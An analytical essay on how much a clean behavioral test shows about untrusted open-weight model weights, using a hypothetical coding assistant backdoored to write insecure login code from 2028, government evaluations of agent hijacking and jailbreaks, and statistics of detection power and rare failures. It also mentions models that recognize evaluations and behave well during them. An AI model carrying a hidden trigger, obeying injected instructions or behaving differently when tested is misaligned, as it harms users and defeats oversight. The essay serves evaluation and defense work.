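# What a clean behavioral evaluation shows about untrusted model weights

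## Untrusted weights and the tests run on them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of what distinguishes one model from another is in its weights, a file of numbers, often many billions, that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer's training software starts with random values, feeds the model enormous amounts of text, and adjusts each number slightly when the model predicts badly. Later training reinforces the answers that people or other programs prefer. No programmer chooses an individual weight, and nobody can read the finished file the way an engineer reads source code.

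Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post by UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This lets a company run the model privately, send no data to its maker, and rely on a version that the maker cannot alter or withdraw.

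Downloaded weights rarely come with a record of how the model was made. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reserves "fully open-source" for releases that include code, training data and weights, and notes that most models described as open include only the weights. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no information about how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had crawled the web for training data. Someone had asked for the crawler's name on the company's public code page but got no reply.

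Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, which found that seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. For many users these are untrusted weights, meaning that the user has no independent reason to trust the publisher (the organization that trained and released the model) or the process that produced the model. The term describes what the user knows and doesn't judge the publisher, so it applies equally to an American or French model that the user knows as little about. Users can test such a model, but a clean result is hard to interpret when somebody might have deliberately hidden something in it.

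### What a signature proves

Downloaders can check a file using a checksum, a short string computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight produces a different string. The publisher posts the string, the downloader recomputes it, and a match shows that the file arrived intact. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the string, so careful publishers add a digital signature. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key's holder released exactly these bytes.

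Checksums and signatures concern only a file's authenticity. A publisher who had trained a hidden behavior into a model would compute the checksum and sign the file in the usual way, and every check would succeed. The checks would also succeed if somebody else had fooled an honest publisher, for example by slipping doctored documents into the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, and that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behavior. Each modification also produces a new file, which the original signature does not cover. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist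 Party (CCP), describes models that companies download once, adapt, rename and build into other products without disclosing where they came from.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored models, proposes a different check, which is to run DeepSeek's weights on your own machine with a network monitor open and see that no packets leave. He is right about this, and it answers a common fear, because weights in the format he describes are data and don't send anything over the network. But the monitor doesn't check what the model writes, so it would miss any harm in model-drafted code that a company ships.

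### A coding assistant that waits for a date

Suppose a company downloads a coding assistant that writes sound code for login pages through the end of 2027. From January 1, 2028, it leaves out one check, so a specially crafted password lets a stranger in. The model has no clock, so it gets the date from the text it reads, such as its instructions, a file header or a log of recent changes.

This is a planted behavior because somebody put it into the model on purpose and meant it to stay unnoticed. It is also a backdoor because it appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. Here the trigger is the date, which is an environmental trigger because 2028 will arrive without any help from the attacker. The attacker could instead have chosen a secret trigger, such as a random string of forty characters that nobody else would type, but would then need a way to get the string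 into the model's input. If the assistant just wrote a bad login page occasionally because its training data contained many of them, that would be an accidental failure.

The company tests the assistant in 2026 by giving it ten thousand coding tasks and scoring the answers for security holes. This is a behavioral evaluation, in which testers supply inputs and score outputs or actions without looking at the weights or the model's internal activity. The testers find no holes. This is a clean result, meaning that none of the failures the evaluation scores for turned up. The result is accurate, but no task carried a date in 2028, so it would have been the same with or without the backdoor. A tester who thought to add a later date to the tasks might well catch this particular backdoor.

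### What official evaluators have measured

The US government's main public tester of foreign models has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to its official NIST page of that title, its mandate covers "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but its published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models have mostly measured other things.

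| Models and date of publication | Capability | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks and refusals | Political censorship | Search for planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Several domains | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Several domains | No | No | Yes, in four languages | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Several domains, plus cost | No | No | No | None reported |
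| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Several domains | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK institute) | Cyber only | No | Refusals of cyber tasks only | No | None reported |

The DeepSeek evaluation was the broadest of these. NIST's published summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The capability gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

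The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI defines agent hijacking as hiding malicious instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent will read while working. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login credentials. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's usual refusals. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

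The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the American ones. On one dataset, V3.1 went along with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI ran the weights on its own hardware, so Ticong concludes that the censorship is in the model itself, not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

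According to the trade publication MeriTalk, CAISI presented the results as preliminary, did not endorse any model, and wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations." The published summary does not mention any search for planted triggers.

These results are not clean, but they are only loosely related to sabotage. The benchmarks measure how well a model resists hijacking and jailbreaking, which are attacks by outsiders. A model from an honest publisher that spent little on safety training would score badly, which is roughly how Hartford explains DeepSeek's numbers. A backdoored model could score very well if its publisher had otherwise trained it with care.

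CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was narrower. CAISI tested cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. It also asked politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model's Chinese answers matched about 26% of the CCP talking points on CAISI's list, and its English answers matched 7%. CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. It warns against comparing these scores with those in the DeepSeek report because it had since added questions. The Kimi report describes no hijacking tests, jailbreak tests or search for triggers.

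The language result also shows that the same weights can behave quite differently depending on a feature of the input unrelated to the question's subject. A tester working only in English would have concluded, correctly for English, that the model was relatively uncensored. Nothing in this suggests a backdoor, and Chinese developers have obvious legal reasons to train for censorship. But CAISI found the difference by varying the language, presumably because it suspected that language would matter. A tester looking for an unknown trigger has no such hint about what to vary.

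The American and British institutes issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's announced deadline for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber skills. One benchmark gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on such tasks. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models,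 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI call their evaluations preliminary. They say that they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and that the simulated network had no active defenders. They report no search for triggers. Anyone who downloaded the weights later and relies on these results must also assume that the file matches the model the institutes tested. Finally, the zero successes out of 41 show what the model can do when someone asks it to attack, not whether it has a planted behavior that it carries out when its user has asked for something else.

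### One clean result, and the question it raises

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a clean result for a model from another Beijing company. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, with four malicious goals, delivered by email, calendar entry or document, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks tailored to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI limits the clean result to the published attacks. The result also covers only the checkpoint (the saved version of the weights) and settings that CAISI ran, and the report warns that tests through Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

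The appendix to the GLM-5.2 report describes each benchmark, and none of them tests for a hidden trigger. CAISI confined its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to capability and cost. None of these five published evaluations reports a search for planted triggers. Some of the tests could still have caught a backdoor by luck, if the trigger appeared in a benchmark task and the resulting behavior lowered the score. The government may also have done unpublished work, since the House committees' report has a classified annex. On the public record, though, no one scored these models for backdoors, so the absence of any reported backdoor is not a clean test result.

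People have still drawn strong conclusions. Hartford tells readers to search the DeepSeek report for evidence of malicious code, saying, "You won't find any, because there isn't any." He concludes from the lack of evidence in the report that the model contains no malicious code. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 essay from the opposite political side, counts the presence of backdoors among the properties that are "all measurable" and proposes that a model which passed a suitable set of standards "would be considered safe." Its author wants more testing and expects Chinese models to fail, but gives a pass much the same weight as Hartford does.

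Others doubt that tests can show this much. The policy researcher Tim Fist told Congress in 2025 that developers can build in backdoors "that we have no good way of detecting." The House Homeland Security Committee found that the behavior of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." Even when sabotage isn't suspected, UK AISI cautions that its cyber results support no inference about a model's other capabilities. Hidden behaviors are much less related to a cyber benchmark than other capabilities are.

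Both camps leave their question vague. The exact question is what we can infer about a hidden behavior Y when these tests find no X. For GLM-5.2, X is obedience to 31 known hijacking attacks, and Y might be a flaw that the model writes into login pages from 2028 on. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clean result if Y is absent divided by its probability if Y is present.

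## When a passed test counts as evidence

A result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second, a rule philosophers call the law of likelihood. The coding assistant's clean result on ten thousand tasks, none with a 2028 date, is therefore no evidence against the backdoor, and another ten thousand such tasks wouldn't help. A pass would count only if the tasks carried a 2028 date, because a backdoored model would then probably fail.

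### The arithmetic of a pass

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a number. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99. Call a model sabotaged if its weights contain a planted behavior of the kind at issue, and sound if they don't. Then:

odds of sabotage after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if sabotaged ÷ probability of the result if sound)

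The prior odds of sabotage have to come from somewhere other than the test. Detection power, d, is the probability that the evaluation would expose the planted behavior if it were there, so a sabotaged model passes with probability 1 − d. If a sound model nearly always passes, a pass multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 1 − d, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1/(1 − d) in favor of soundness.

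Suppose the user starts with a 1% probability that the weights have the problem being tested for, and d is the probability that the test would detect it if present. If d is 0.9, a pass multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by 0.1, giving 1 to 990, or about 0.1%. If d is 0.05, the multiplier is 0.95 and the probability falls only to about 0.95%. The two test reports could have identical wording, since the testers found nothing in either case.

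The shortcut fails when acceptable models often fail the test too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the same ratio for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Suppose a procedure flags 90% of bad models. If it also flags 10% of acceptable ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is bad by 0.11. If it flags 85% of acceptable ones, the multiplier is only 0.67, and a user who began at 1% is still at 0.67%. If it flags 90% of both, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. An auditor who flags every odd answer as a possible backdoor may therefore have a high d, but the user learns little on the rare occasions when that auditor passes a model.

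### Crude and careful sabotage

A single d treats all sabotage as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of the 1% is crude, such as a backdoor whose trigger is a common word that turns up in ordinary test questions. The evaluation catches this kind with d = 0.95. The other half is careful, with a trigger that testers are unlikely to think of, and d = 0.02. (These values are invented. Experimenters who plant backdoors and then look for them have measured real ones.)

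Out of 100,000 models with these proportions, 99,000 are sound, and practically all of those pass. Of the 500 crudely sabotaged models, 25 pass, as do 490 of the 500 carefully sabotaged ones. So 99,515 models pass, of which 515, or about 0.52%, are sabotaged. About 95% of those 515 were carefully sabotaged.

The passed test has roughly halved the total risk, but the probability of careful sabotage has only fallen from 0.50% to 0.49%. Almost all of the reduction is in the risk of less careful sabotage, so a user who mainly worried about a competent adversary is about as badly off as before.

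The mixture also makes a second test less useful than the first, which has already caught most of the easy cases. Even if the second test had an independent chance of catching each remaining sabotaged model, it would catch only about 34 of the 515, and the risk after two passes would be 0.48%. Using the average d across both kinds, 0.485, for the second test would wrongly put that risk at about 0.27%, because the average gives the right total only for the first test. To do better, the testers need a different kind of test with a higher d against careful sabotage.

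For n independent trials, Kaur's formula raises the multiplier to the power n. This works if every sabotaged model has the same chance of failing each trial, but the mixture breaks that assumption. Trials are also easy to miscount. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would mean starting over with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

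### Absence of evidence

A common reply to anyone who trusts a clean result is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The saying comes from Victorian geology, and an 1895 article credited it to the geologist Dugald Bell. But in 1897 Bell himself treated a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. He denied that the sea had once covered certain land because it would have left traces in many places, and hardly any had been found.

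Bell was entitled to do this, according to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who concluded in a 2009 analysis that the maxim is false if taken literally. Strevens (2008) gives a short proof in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on that analysis. If a sabotaged model is more likely than a sound one to fail a test, it must be less likely to pass, because each model's chances of passing and failing add up to one. So any test that could have produced evidence of sabotage yields at least some evidence of soundness when the model passes.

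A failed search may provide very little evidence. Sober's main example is a search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one would support the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, so not finding one must count against it. But an expedition can easily miss a fossil, or there may be none to find even if the animal existed, so failing to find one barely changes the odds. On Sober's reading, people who repeat the maxim are rounding a small amount of evidence down to zero. This is harmless when d is 0.05, but when d is 0.9 it ignores a tenfold reduction in the odds.

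Hartford infers that DeepSeek's weights contain no malicious code from the fact that CAISI's report describes none. Arguing from absence can be sound, but this inference fails because CAISI reported no search for planted triggers. Its chance d of detecting most triggers was therefore close to zero, and the report would be almost equally likely to describe no malicious code whether or not the weights contained any.

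In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that this probabilistic account is incomplete. Geologists disagree about when the Earth's plates began to move, and some argue from the absence of certain rocks in very old formations, even though rocks that old often don't survive. Brewer defends them because provisionally accepting that the rocks never formed pushes researchers to examine their assumptions, such as how fast those rocks erode. That is good advice for a researcher studying backdoor tests, who could assume that a model is clean and then ask what a backdoor would have to look like for every test to have missed it. It is much worse advice for a company choosing a model, because a wrong assumption may lead the company to ship a login page with a security hole, while a geologist would only lose some time.

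### Mayo's severity requirement

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Her severity requirement is that the data must agree with the claim, and that it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test.

A pass is consistent with the claim that a model contains no planted behavior. If the claim is false, the test had probability d of exposing the behavior, so for a simple pass-or-fail verdict, severity and detection power are the same number. At d = 0.9, the pass is good evidence. At d = 0.05, Mayo would deny that it is evidence at all, while a Bayesian would multiply the odds of planted behavior by 0.95, but this difference should not change what anyone does in practice. Some researchers already design software tests to Mayo's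 standard. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a test built to flag, with high probability, any algorithm that fails to predict specifically what it is supposed to predict.

The accounts also agree about the mixture, though they express it differently. A claim can be false in many ways, and in a worked example about water temperature, Mayo computes severity for the false case that is hardest to tell from the claim. If we do the same for the example above, "no crude sabotage" passes with severity 0.95, but "no sabotage" passes with severity 0.02, because careful sabotage is one of the ways it could be false. Mayo also wants testers to report at least one conclusion that their data do not warrant. An evaluator who followed this rule would report both results, and readers would be much less likely to take "no crude sabotage" to mean "no sabotage".

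Mayo warns against relying on likelihood ratios alone. Seeing one white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black," since the second hypothesis makes the sighting impossible. But it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% rather than, say, 30%. Likewise, a pass in the mixture example favors a sound model over a crudely sabotaged one by 20 to 1, but over a carefully sabotaged one by only 1.02 to 1. Citing only the first ratio as evidence of soundness ignores careful sabotage. A Bayesian can avoid this omission by including every kind of sabotage, but must then decide how probable each kind is.

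Mayo also objects that likelihood ratios don't account for selection. Suppose a publisher runs ten evaluations and releases only the ones its model passes. Readers will see only passes whether or not the model is sound. Mayo argues that likelihood ratios miss this because they use only the data in hand and ignore what the procedure would have produced in other circumstances. The natural Bayesian reply is to include the selection when asking how probable the published results are under each hypothesis, which brings the ratio back toward one. This works if the reader knows about the selection.

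### Where they part over the prior

The disagreement is about the prior. At d = 0.9, the severity of a pass is 0.9 for every publisher, but the probability of sabotage after the pass is about 0.1% for a user who began at 1%, 9% for one who began at 50%, and 47% for one who began at 90%. Mayo wants to measure how well a test has probed a claim rather than how probable the claim is.

Critics think this misses what people want to know. Colin Howson, a Bayesian philosopher, gave the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is wrong for 5% of sick people and 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance that they are ill is only about 2%, even though the test was severe.

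*Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog, answers with the example of Isaac, a student who does very well on a test of college readiness but comes from Fewready Town, where only one student in a thousand is ready. A critic who uses that rate as Isaac's prior will conclude that he is almost certainly unready, whatever his score. The post objects that the town's rate is not a probability for Isaac, and that a student with the same scores from a better-prepared town would be judged ready. Similarly, if a user gives every model from one country a high prior probability of sabotage, an individual model from that country must pass a far more powerful test than an American or French model to reach the same final probability.

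Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews this long argument and fully supports neither side. Dethier argues that Howson is wrong to accuse classical statisticians of ignoring base rates, because they use them when the frequency is known, as when a person is drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease. (No such rate exists for sabotage in open-weight models.) But Dethier doubts that Isaac's case will persuade committed Bayesians.

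Dethier's paper discusses lotteries. The holder of one ticket in ten thousand can be nearly certain of losing, but would be just as certain if the ticket were the winner, so the belief doesn't track the truth. The same is true of a user who starts with a 1% estimate of sabotage and skips testing. The user's belief that the model is sound is 99% likely to be right, but the user would hold it just as firmly about a sabotaged model. A pass at d = 0.05 barely improves on this, because 95% of sabotaged models would also pass.

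Both quantities seem useful, but to different people. A company deciding whether to deploy a model has to assume a prior, because its decision will imply a high or low one even if it never states it. An evaluator can report d for each kind of sabotage without assuming a prior, and readers can then apply their own view of the model's publisher.

### When nobody knows d

This reasoning depends on d, which testers know for backdoors they planted themselves but not for whatever a real saboteur might have done. They can try a range of values for d and see how the conclusions change.

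| Detection power d | A pass multiplies the odds by | Sabotage after a pass, from 1% | Sabotage after a pass, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95% | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.11% |

If d is at most one half, a pass cuts the risk by no more than about half. A large reduction requires a d near one. So anyone who says that a clean result has made sabotage very unlikely, when it wasn't already, is assuming a high d and should give a reason to believe it.

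A user can also start from a decision and calculate the d that would justify it. Kaur derives the threshold from the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If deploying a sabotaged model would be k times as harmful as needlessly delaying a sound one, the user should deploy only if the odds of sabotage after the test are at most 1/k. With a 1% prior probability of sabotage and a k of 100, the user could almost deploy without testing. The test needs a d of about 0.90 if k is 1,000, and about 0.99 if k is 10,000. The user can compare these requirements with what the testers did, even without knowing d exactly.

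Strevens raises a deeper version of the objection. The chance of missing a fossil that exists depends on how the animal lived, whether its remains turned to stone and where the expedition dug. Paleontologists disagree about these factors, so they disagree about how strongly finding nothing counts against the fossil's existence. Strevens concludes that failing to find something is typically not objective evidence, and that agreeing on whether it counts for or against a hypothesis is worthless without some agreement on how much.

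The same thing happens with weights. Suppose two analysts share the 1% prior and agree that the test detects crude sabotage with probability 0.95 and careful sabotage with probability 0.02. One thinks 90% of possible sabotage is crude, so the overall d is 0.86 and a pass lowers the probability of sabotage to 0.14%. The other thinks 90% is careful, so d is 0.11 and the same pass lowers it to 0.89%. Their estimates differ sixfold only because they disagree about what a saboteur would be like. The problem is worse with weights than with fossils, because a saboteur can plan around the test.

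Still, Strevens is too pessimistic for anyone who has to make a decision. Both analysts will reject the model if the user's limit is 0.1% and accept it if the limit is 1%, so their dispute matters only for limits in between. They also agree that the pass is almost no evidence against careful sabotage, which may be the more important finding.

Evaluators could narrow the range by measuring d on a positive control, a model known to have the property the test is meant to find. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them, and argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without that rate. For backdoors, the control would be a model that somebody has sabotaged without telling the testers how. The resulting d applies to sabotage that resembles the control's. It will be too high if the real saboteur was more careful, or if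 the model under test can recognize an evaluation and behave well during it while the control cannot.

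## What clean tests prove about rare accidental failures

Testers can calculate a test's detection power against an accidental failure, because the failure occurs at some rate in ordinary work and the test is a sample of that work. They mostly have to guess it for sabotage. Suppose the coding assistant has no backdoor but accidentally leaves a security hole on a fraction p of tasks. The chance that n independent tasks all come out clean is (1 − p)^n, so the detection power is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten thousand tasks, that is almost 100% for a fault that appears once in a thousand tasks, 63% for one in ten thousand, and about 10% for one in a hundred thousand.

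### The rule of three

The company doesn't know p, but it can ask which values of p would make its clean result surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

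| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day this allows at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Three thousand clean trials are compatible with a thousand failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. To get the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, the testers need about three million clean trials, and even then the service might fail once a day.

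These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% describes the procedure: if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit, which would require a prior. (A user who starts out thinking every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely does get practically the same number.)

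Most published safety tests are at the small end of the table. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can put an upper limit of about 1 in 174 on the failure rate. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items and can lower that limit to 1 in 701. A model that produced harmful output on one in a thousand prompts would get through AdvBench with no failures 59% of the time.

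### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with computers that fly aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

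Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. They argue that software has a failure rate, even though it doesn't wear out and a program is either correct or incorrect, because inputs arrive unpredictably and so a program with a fault fails unpredictably. If a system is allowed to fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion, its average time to failure must be 10 billion hours. A single copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years before testers could expect to see one failure, and ten thousand copies running at once would need 114 years.

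Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the failure rate, and extend the line. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that line, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that testing can't confirm independence. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a hundred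 years of testing would most likely show none, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini put the argument in Bayesian form. For an observer who starts with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first. For a language model, 3,000 clean trials give an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and a service with a million requests a day handles 3,000 in about four minutes. Prior knowledge can justify more confidence, but then most of that confidence comes from the prior knowledge and not from the test. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and tests for only a thousand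 must practically have believed in the million hours before testing.

Some engineers are less pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures show that the time needed depends on how much faster a system can receive inputs in testing than in use. A flight computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, so testing cannot get far ahead of use. If a system received only one input a day and testers could run ten a second, the million years would shrink to 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this favorable case, since testers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real users. Three million trials are expensive, but they take far less than a million years.

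### Reaching beyond plain counting

A plain count records only whether each answer was a failure. This discards information, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore get a good answer 9,999 times and a bad one once. Several recent methods get more information from each trial by using these probabilities, or some other measure of how close an answer came to failing.

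Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that never occurred in the test. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer will show the unwanted behavior. This probability is tiny for most queries, and much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries where it is highest. So they look at how the highest probability grows as queries accumulate. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability should move toward zero by a constant factor. They fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

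Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 9 million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 3,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from about −16 to about −8. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will be at −4, or 2%, and the worst of 100,000 will be at −2, or 14%. A tester who had asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have reported a clean result.

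Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings of this experiment, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same instructions.

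The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude ahead, and they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the trend continues. If a fault depends on something that no test query comes near, such as an unusual file format, the ten highest values will probably contain no sign of it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the query fixed and study how a model's answers vary at random. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

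Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, but importance sampling can reduce the number needed. The method adds a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers much more likely, samples from this altered copy, and then corrects for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Under the rule of three, 500 clean answers from the original model would only give an upper limit of 1 in 167.

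The method requires a reliable judge of what is harmful and access to the weights, which open-weight models provide. The altered copy must also fail in the same ways as the original. If the copy is harmful in other ways, the estimate will tend to be too low.

The same experiments show that the probability of harm on one query can be a poor guide to the probability on another. Angell and colleagues had a different model reword the requests, without trying to trick the target, and this alone could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance after one rewording. A tester therefore needs estimates for many queries. Angell and colleagues could use 30% of a large set of rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest.

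These methods produce estimates, which can err in either direction. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a lower bound on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. It treats all possible answers as a tree, where each branch is a next token with a known probability. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too. The algorithm searches the branches that look most dangerous and adds up the probability of the harmful ones it finds. Since it may have missed others, the true probability is at least this total.

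In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful answers and could only put the chance between zero and 5.2%. The method can therefore prove that a model is not perfectly safe on a given prompt, but it can't prove that the model is safe, because there may be harm among the possible answers it didn't search. They still have to count clean samples to get an upper limit on the chance of harm.

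In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many answers a user can request before getting an unsafe one. They train a program to predict this number from the prompt, then adjust its predictions until the true number is at least as high as predicted for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even if successive answers to the same prompt depend on each other, but the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution. It also holds only on average over prompts, so the 10% of exceptions could include the ones a particular user cares about most.

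Prompts pose a further difficulty because nobody knows their probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) get around this by inventing a distribution. Their system, RareTrap, draws random numbers and turns them into 40-token prompts using the vocabulary of a chosen language model. It scores the answers by severity, keeps the worst tenth of 1,000 prompts, and randomly changes these until it has a new batch that is at least as bad. Each round reaches a level of severity that is ten times rarer under the invented distribution.

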